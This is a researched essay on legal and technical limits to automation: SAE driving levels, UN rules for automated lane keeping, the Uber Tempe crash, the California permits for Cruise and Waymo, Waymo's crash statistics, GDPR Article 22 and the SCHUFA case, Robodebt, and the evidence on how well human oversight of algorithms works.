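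Manufacturers set the domain, and may choose it to suit what the technology can do, to increase revenue or to manage their own risk. J3016 imposes no requirements, so enlarging the domain does not violate it, and any outside check has to come from the law. Manufacturers are under commercial pressure to enlarge the domain. Wendling doubted the business case for a private car that could drive itself only within a fixed area, because it would be of limited use to its owner.

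A government can legally restrict where a car may drive itself without necessarily changing the car's level of automation. If a system could drive on every road in the United States but the law prevented it from entering Canada or Mexico, SAE International would still class it as level 5.

### From a German legal study to a worldwide standard

The levels grew out of a study by the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) of what automation would mean for drivers' legal duties. The study, published in German in 2012 and in English in 2013, distinguished five degrees of automation, including driving with no automation. In May 2013 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own five-level scale. The highest level on that scale covered what SAE later divided into levels 4 and 5.

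SAE largely adopted the German scale and added level 5, along with terms such as "dynamic driving task". The US Department of Transportation then used SAE's levels in its 2016 Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking credits that policy with making J3016 the de facto global standard.

SAE calls the levels descriptive and "technical rather than legal", but lawmakers have used them as thresholds. Some US states define an autonomous vehicle as roughly one with a system at level 3 or above. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) noted that level 2 was the highest level that many states allowed without formal regulation. A company that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to design even a very capable system for level 2 and leave responsibility with the driver. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites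 2018 research that found regulators had concentrated on fully autonomous systems and overlooked the level 2 systems in millions of cars.

### The jump in responsibility after level 2

Between levels 2 and 3, the duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the system. But according to NHTSA guidance quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, a good level 2 system and a level 3 system may appear the same to an average driver. The paper also reports a study of liability that found existing law ambiguous about the driver's responsibility at level 3.

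Canellas and Haga, who research how people work with automation in aviation and the military, consider level 2 badly designed. They compare the driver to someone whose teammate has the only copy of the instructions and may stop working at any moment without notice. That person must then finish the job immediately and take all the blame if it fails. The driver also has to decide when to use the system, although its limits may be hidden. Engineers have known since the 1950s that people are bad at monitoring machines, so Canellas and Haga conclude that crashes with inattentive drivers were foreseeable and that designers could be liable for them.

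Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 scale, reportedly never meant levels to prescribe how automation should be designed and considered NHTSA's vehicle categories a poor use of them.

This criticism applies more to level 2 products than to the classification, since renaming level 2 would not make its drivers more attentive. But a regulator that accepts the category without asking whether drivers can do their part is assuming that they can. Manufacturers monitor drivers to make them do their part, but this does not always work. Wendling said in 2021 that every level 2 system on the road monitored drivers in some way, but that drivers could defeat Tesla's steering-wheel sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel. Super Cruise used a camera to follow the driver's face and switched itself off if the driver stopped paying attention.

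Level 3 has a similar difficulty at the moment of handover. J3016 requires the system to allow enough time for an appropriate response but gives no figure beyond "several seconds", and someone absorbed in a film may need longer than someone glancing at a map. Wendling replied that a level 3 vehicle has to manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation itself before it hands over, and that Germany had already written this into law. If a system meets that requirement, the user never has to take over instantly. But if the system fails to recognise an emergency, the user would still face it without warning.

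### Marketing names and the impression of a ladder

Some companies present their systems as more autonomous than they are, which the researcher Liza Dixon calls "autonowashing". Suppliers have advertised "Level 2-Plus" systems, a category that does not exist in J3016. Wendling insisted that there is nothing between levels 2 and 3, because the person in the driver's seat either has to keep watching or does not. She expected the threat of lawsuits and complaints from competitors to deter companies from claiming level 3 for a level 2 system. But a company could still choose a suggestive name and state the correct level in the manual. Canellas and Haga cite a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance, in which owners' willingness to look away or do other things suggested that some misunderstood what their cars could do.

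SAE's J3016 advises against the misleading term "self-driving", which people use for everything from partial assistance to a car with no driver. It also avoids "autonomous", partly because a vehicle that depends on outside communication is not self-sufficient.

In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) object to the whole scale. They argue that a classification meant to give engineers clarity now serves developers far more than the public. Numbering the levels from 0 to 5 implies that progress means more autonomy and that every system should eventually reach level 5. They would rather ask under what conditions a system works and who benefits when it does.

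SAE says the levels are categories and that level 4 is not "better" than level 3. But its committee also lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among its improvements to the German scale, and each level adds a duty for the machine, so readers may understandably see the levels as a ranking. This matters for limits on autonomy because a town that permanently restricts a level 4 shuttle to one route may appear to have stopped partway up the scale, even if the shuttle does everything the town needs.

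### Alternatives based on the person's role

Several alternatives to the SAE levels classify driving automation by what a person has to do. Koopman (2021), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed four modes for public discussion: assistive, supervised, automated and autonomous. In supervised mode, the car handles steering and speed but the driver must keep watching, so the name describes the driver's job. Koopman meant the modes to complement the SAE levels, which engineers could keep using.

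*Driving Automation Definitions*, on law professor Bryant Walker Smith's website Newly Possible, separates kinds of trip from kinds of vehicle and feature. A person may have to drive on one kind of trip to stay safe, but on another only to reach the destination. This describes the difference between level 3 and level 4 on the motorway trip without using level numbers. Smith's simple test for level 2 is that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

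NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* keeps SAE's numbers but adds descriptions of the person's role. At level 2 "you drive, you monitor", at level 3 the system drives but "you must be available", and at levels 4 and 5 "you ride". *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traces how SAE also paid more attention to people's roles in later editions of its standard, and eventually to fleet operators and remote assistance.

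Wendling accepted that J3016 "could be other than it is" but defended it as comprehensive and consistent. She also said its critics would lack the vocabulary for their arguments without it. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) also favours improving the levels over starting again. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) found that no alternative was yet as widely accepted.

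*A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) is probably the most useful proposal for setting limits. It combines the SAE level and a code for the operational design domain in one label. The code gives the country, the other road users, the types of road and the conditions, such as day and night driving in dry or wet weather but not in ice, snow or fog. The label also shows how close the system is to being ready for use. It would distinguish an airport shuttle from a robotaxi even when both are at level 4, and a regulator could tell from the code where and in what conditions each is meant to operate.

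## Legal limits on self-driving cars

Some regulators have turned the operational design domain into a legal limit on what a car may do by itself. The clearest example is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a level 3 feature for motorways. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. When one party approves a type of car, the others recognise the approval.

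### From 60 to 130 km/h

The first version of the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping systems capped their speed at 60 km/h. It also allowed the systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so drivers could use them mainly in motorway traffic jams. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raises the maximum speed to 130 km/h but sets extra conditions for speeds above 60 km/h.

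| Requirement | Up to 60 km/h | Above 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which sensors must detect an obstacle ahead | 46 metres | 50 metres at 70 km/h, rising to 150 metres at 130 km/h |
| Emergency stop without the driver | The car may stop in its own lane | The car must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place |
| Pedestrian walking across the road in plain view | The car must avoid a collision | The car must try to make a collision less likely |

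The detection distances are based on braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. If a car slows by 5 metres per second every second, as the regulation assumes, it needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 130 metres from 130 km/h. A range of 150 metres therefore leaves the system about 20 metres, or roughly half a second, to react at 130 km/h. Inspectors can check on a test track whether the sensors reach that far. The rule on pedestrians is weaker at high speed, where safety depends more on keeping people off the motorway.

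Germany proposed the higher limit in September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which reproduces reports of the UN sessions, lists 11 other delegations as "rather supportive", among them China, France and the United Kingdom. It also records that Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposal. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the change in June 2022, and it came into force in January 2023.

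Hardly any level 3 cars had been on the road by the time of the vote. Honda had leased 100 in Japan from March 2021, and Mercedes-Benz introduced its system only in 2022. The UN therefore relied on engineering requirements for the higher speed when it raised the cap, rather than on years of safe driving at 60 km/h.

The regulation also governs how the car returns control to the driver. When the system detects a fault or is about to leave its permitted conditions, it must alert the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration, and switch off any film on the car's display. It must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car stops itself, normally at least ten seconds after the first alert. Level 3 does not itself require this stop. The system must also monitor the driver through signs such as blinking and head movements, and warn the driver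 if it cannot confirm that they are available.

### How long drivers need to take over

Experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not for all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control on a motorway when nothing urgent was happening. When participants had no other task, they took a median of about 4.6 seconds, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. When they were reading, the median rose to about 6 seconds and the slowest took 21 seconds.

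*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to take back control. They responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. A driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic, so the average does not show that three seconds is a safe allowance. *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds and found that drivers given the shorter warning decided sooner but generally made worse decisions.

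A rule based on how quickly the average driver takes over would give the slowest drivers too little time. Regulation No. 157 deals with this by requiring the car to stop if nobody takes over. But a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard, which is a good reason to require the ability to change lanes before allowing higher speeds.

### Level 3 cars on the market

Carmakers made little use of the higher limit. Mercedes raised the top speed of its Drive Pilot only to 95 km/h. BMW's system, on sale from March 2024, worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways and cost an extra 6,000 euros, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. S&P Global (2026) attributes customers' disappointment with such systems to their limited usefulness and frequent deactivation.

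By 2026 BMW had left level 3 automated driving out of its revised 7 Series, and Mercedes had shelved Drive Pilot (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026). Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, had already shelved its own programme in 2025. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low for level 3 to make money. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in November that BMW was still developing the technology.

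Mercedes now offers an assistant, marketed as "Level 2++", that can steer from door to door and works on more roads than Drive Pilot did, but the driver must supervise it throughout. A narrow operational design domain probably made level 3 less attractive to buyers. The legal speed limit cannot be the whole explanation, because it had been 130 km/h for three years and neither company's system came close to that speed.

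### The crash in Tempe

The return to level 2 means that safety again depends on a supervising driver. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, had already shown how that can fail. On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's system was driving, and an employee sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an interior camera. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

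| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser sensor detects her, and the system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
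| 2.5 | It predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

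The sensors had detected the woman in time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

Uber had deliberately limited the system's authority to brake. Engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent stops, so they programmed the one-second pause to let the system check the hazard or the operator take over. The system gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, it could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would only reduce the severity of the impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.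 Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

These restrictions left emergencies to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. On this trip she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the final three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause, but called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, much as Bainbridge's work on supervision would predict.

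The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had camera recordings of its operators but rarely reviewed them. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, while Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, used two, according to Fortune (2019). After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring operators in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

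The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Limiting the car's autonomy made it more dangerous in this case, because the limit disabled automatic emergency braking but did not ensure that a person was ready to brake instead.

### Permits that regulators can widen or withdraw

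Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for self-driving car tests, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. Uber had moved its test cars there in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company would not apply for a testing permit. Strict limits in one state may therefore just move testing to a neighbouring state.

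California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one and offering driverless cars for public use. The permits specify where and in what conditions a company's cars may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Officials can change these limits for one company at a time, without a new law.

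California regulators changed Cruise's limits three times in 2023. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had Cruise halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October but let it continue testing with human drivers.

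The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it footage that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. The DMV acted within about three weeks of the crash, but a regulator that depends on a company for its information can be slow to learn that a limit needs tightening.

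Waymo kept its permits, and in November 2025 California's DMV greatly enlarged the area where its cars may drive without a human driver. Waymo also opened motorway trips to the public that month. At the end of 2025 Tesla held only the DMV's permit for testing with a human driver, so its ride service around San Francisco had an employee at the wheel. In Austin, Texas, where the state then required no comparable permit, Tesla had been carrying passengers since June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. Texas passed a law that year requiring state authorisation for driverless cars. Because a driverless car has no driver to fine, California police have been able since July 2026 to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule.

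### The UN's wider regulation

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, including cars without driver's controls. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters. The rules take two legal forms because the United States and some other countries do not belong to the agreement behind Regulation No. 157. The United Nations (2026) circulated the form for countries that do belong, draft Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

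The new rules differ from Regulation No. 157 in how they establish safety. The manufacturer must present a "safety case", which the law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer must monitor its cars on the road and report how they perform. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely on these methods more than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

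A safety case can cover situations that no list of tests anticipates, which matters for a car that drives through cities. But it is harder to check than a detection range of 150 metres, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. China plans more detailed national requirements. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called for further refinement as the technology matures (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

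### The cost of waiting

Delaying driverless cars also leads to more road deaths if the cars are safer than the people they replace. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, compared road deaths if driverless cars were allowed on sale once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with deaths if they were held back until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Nobody knew how quickly the cars would improve or how quickly people would adopt them, so Kalra and Groves calculated deaths for many combinations of assumptions.

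Releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the short-term scenarios, often hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, early release never saved fewer lives than waiting, and in some scenarios it saved over half a million more.

A simplified calculation shows how a small initial advantage can produce such large numbers. The lives saved in a year equal the usual number of deaths, multiplied by the share of driving that the cars do and by how much safer they are. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If driverless cars did 10 per cent of the driving and were 10 per cent safer, they would save 370 lives a year. If they eventually did 80 per cent of the driving and were 90 per cent safer, they would save about 26,600. If a strict rule delayed this whole development by five years, then once the cars reached that later level, the total loss would be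 five years of the larger benefit, or about 133,000 lives, even though the cars would have saved few lives in their first years.

The result depends on the assumption that waiting delays improvement as well as adoption. Driving on public roads does improve the cars, but if developers could improve them almost as fast in simulation and with small test fleets, waiting would do much less harm. The calculation also leaves out the risk that early crashes could turn the public or regulators against the technology and delay it further. Cruise's collapse shows that this risk is real, although Waymo continued to grow afterward.

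Permits are a compromise between general release and a ban. They let companies gather experience with a small fleet in one city while exposing relatively few people to its mistakes. This weakens the argument that caution must lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths. But once a fleet has proved much safer than human drivers, delaying its expansion still leaves people exposed to worse driving.

### Waymo's safety record

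The best evidence that driverless cars can pass RAND's stricter thresholds comes from Waymo. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo cars with no one at the wheel, up to January 2025, with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same areas.

Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). Junction crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag were 91 per cent less common (76 to 98). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. Crashes with serious injuries were 85 per cent less common, but this figure is less precise because such crashes are rare. Waymo's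 later figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, showed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

Waymo researchers carried out the study, and critics object that a company should not be the main judge of its own product. Outsiders can check much of the analysis because federal rules require the crash reports it uses, but Waymo supplied the mileage. A study with the insurer Swiss Re measured liability claims instead. Waymo had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26. Waymo staff helped write that study too, but crash reports and insurance claims agree, so the result is less likely to come from a favourable choice of data.

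Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard, because human crash rates include drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. But the average is more relevant to deciding whether to allow robotaxis if their passengers would otherwise have travelled with a typical mix of drivers.

Koopman, who proposed the four driving modes, has argued that Waymo has not driven far enough to show that it reduces deaths, and the arithmetic supports him. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Susan Paddock wrote RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). At that rate *r*, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*r*. A fleet would therefore need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it had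 a lower death rate than human drivers. People have already died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Even if Waymo was not at fault, a comparison that counts every fatal crash would need more miles because of these deaths.

Crash rates also leave out some dangerous behaviour. In 2025 the school district in Austin reported about 20 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and Waymo had to recall its software although no child had been hurt. Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they have driven. The evidence on deaths is weaker, and the findings do not necessarily apply to new cities, motorways in bad weather or other companies' cars.

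### Why evidence could move the limits

Regulators could base Waymo's expansion on evidence largely because crashes are easy to count. Minor collisions are frequent enough that a difference in injury rates shows up within tens of millions of miles, long before deaths can be measured reliably. Since 2021, federal rules have also required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, so regulators don't have to rely on the companies' publicity. The speed limit in Regulation No. 157 was raised to 130 km/h without a comparable record, though the conditions attached to the increase could be measured on a test track.

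A self-driving car's failure also does limited harm. One bad decision can kill people nearby, but society can survive the mistake and learn from it, so officials could allow a small fleet before they had proof that it was safe. The harm is less limited when a whole fleet shares a fault. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at once and the company had to suspend its service.

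Finally, officials can reverse a decision that turns out to be wrong. The DMV could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road because it knew which company ran them and had legal power over its permits. The harm from any one crash was small enough that the suspension was still useful after a three-week delay.

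## The right not to be judged by a machine alone

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people in the European Union the right not to be subject to certain decisions made without human involvement, such as the refusal of a loan. France adopted an earlier version of this idea in 1978, when it barred its courts from judging anyone's conduct on the basis of a computer-generated profile. A 1995 European directive then required every member state to give people a right similar to the one in Article 22.

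Article 22 normally limits automation of the decision to level 5 or below on the ten-level scale. A computer may collect the data, calculate a score and recommend a refusal, but a person has to decide.

### Which decisions the law covers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision has legal effects if, for example, it ends a contract or denies a housing benefit. The GDPR's examples of significant decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Most personalised advertising falls outside the rule because it affects people too little.

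The word "solely" could have let companies evade the rule by paying an employee to click "approve" on everything the computer proposes. But under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions to this right. An organisation may fully automate a decision if the person has expressly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or if EU or national law authorises it. Where the organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human look at the case, but this human review happens only on request and after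 the automated decision has been made.

### One refused loan

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in a case about credit scores. A German bank had refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. The bank relied on a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency, that estimated how likely she was to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data behind the score and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank alone had made the decision to refuse the loan.

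The CJEU rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects even people who have never heard of it.

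How the judgment applies to a loan like OQ's depends on how the bank uses the score. If software rejects every applicant below a certain score, the refusal is plainly automated. If an employee sees the score and turns down nearly everyone below the threshold, SCHUFA has in effect made the decision and needs one of the three exceptions. If the employee also studies payslips and savings, and regularly lends to people with low scores, Article 22 probably does not apply. The Court did not say how often a lender must depart from the score, so it is unclear where the second situation ends and the third begins. The ruling did not get OQ her loan, and it left the German court to determine whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

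In 2025 the Court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month. It held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in the credit assessment. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

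Data protection authorities enforce Article 22 and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had rejected credit card applications automatically and then failed to give customers proper reasons. Violations are hard to spot because a letter of refusal looks the same whether or not anybody read the application.

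### Why a person should decide

One reason for the limit is that, although people make mistakes too, a fault in a program affects everyone whose case fits the same pattern. Another is that a person who wants to contest a decision needs somebody who can listen and reconsider. The limit is also meant to keep a person responsible for the decision, since nobody can question or dismiss a computer, and its owner may blame the software.

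The remaining reason is dignity. The lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that the rule protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". This argument would still apply if the machine were more accurate than any human. It is also the easiest to doubt, because an applicant might well prefer an accurate program to a prejudiced bank manager, and an official who mechanically follows a checklist also treats people as objects.

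Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a simple automated error can do. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a computer program to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The program divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

The method fails for anyone with an irregular income. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and received benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The year's income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the program would calculate that the student had failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 altogether, and would demand some of the benefits back. To disprove the debt, the student would have to find payslips that could be several years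 old.

Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies, often by asking employers for records, and had handled about 20,000 cases a year. Without these checks, the system could start about 20,000 a week. The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It later repaid or cancelled the debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and another A$475 million in a second settlement in 2025. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

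Robodebt used simple division rather than AI, and the computer was not mainly to blame. Officials went ahead with the scheme even though government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful. Human review of individual cases is a weak protection against a bad policy. A caseworker who checked the payslips could have corrected the student's debt, but could not have stopped the scheme.

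### Moving the limit

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the developers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Organisations that use such a system must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

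Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so having someone who watches the system and can step in may be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but on 16 June the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The delay became law in July, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

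Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace the right with a statement that organisations may automate decisions on the existing three grounds. More importantly, it proposed to widen the contract exception. At present, a bank will struggle to show that fully automating a loan decision is "necessary" if an employee could easily make it. Under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could count as necessary "regardless of whether" a human could have made it. Banks could then automate most lending without consent, though a refused applicant could still demand a human review.

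EU governments resisted part of this. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a first draft from the Council, which represents the governments, because it appeared to drop the change to Article 22 (EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, brought back a change to the article. It worded the article as a right again but still allowed companies to automate decisions that a human could also make.

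The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, and the Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). A draft report by two of the Parliament's committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the two sides agree, Article 22 stays as it is. The pressure to loosen it comes mainly from the wish to save money. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes an Irish minister's promise that the whole package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation".

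Britain has already gone further by repealing its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on almost any lawful ground, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

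A British lender can therefore refuse a loan automatically without the applicant's consent or a claim of necessity, and the applicant can then ask for a person to review the decision. This is much cheaper than having staff read every application, and reviewers spend their time on disputed cases. But the safeguard depends on applicants complaining, and an applicant who doesn't know that her file contains an error has little reason to complain.

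### Whether human review improves decisions

All these laws assume that a human reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green of the University of Michigan questioned this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from various countries that required people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some left the final decision to an official, and others required the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green compared what the policies expected of people with experimental research on what people can do.

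Green concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. They follow bad advice from algorithms, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the result worse. He also thought the policies gave false reassurance, because an agency could adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the official who was supposed to catch its errors. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the planned oversight works before relying on it.

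From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change the result, but the civil rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Staff had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their superiors.

However, officials do not always trust machines too much. In three experiments in the Netherlands, some of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023) found that participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The Polish staff may have deferred to the program more because of their working conditions than because of any special trust in computers.

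The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people performed alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed differences in performance in standard deviations.

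| Comparison | Average difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

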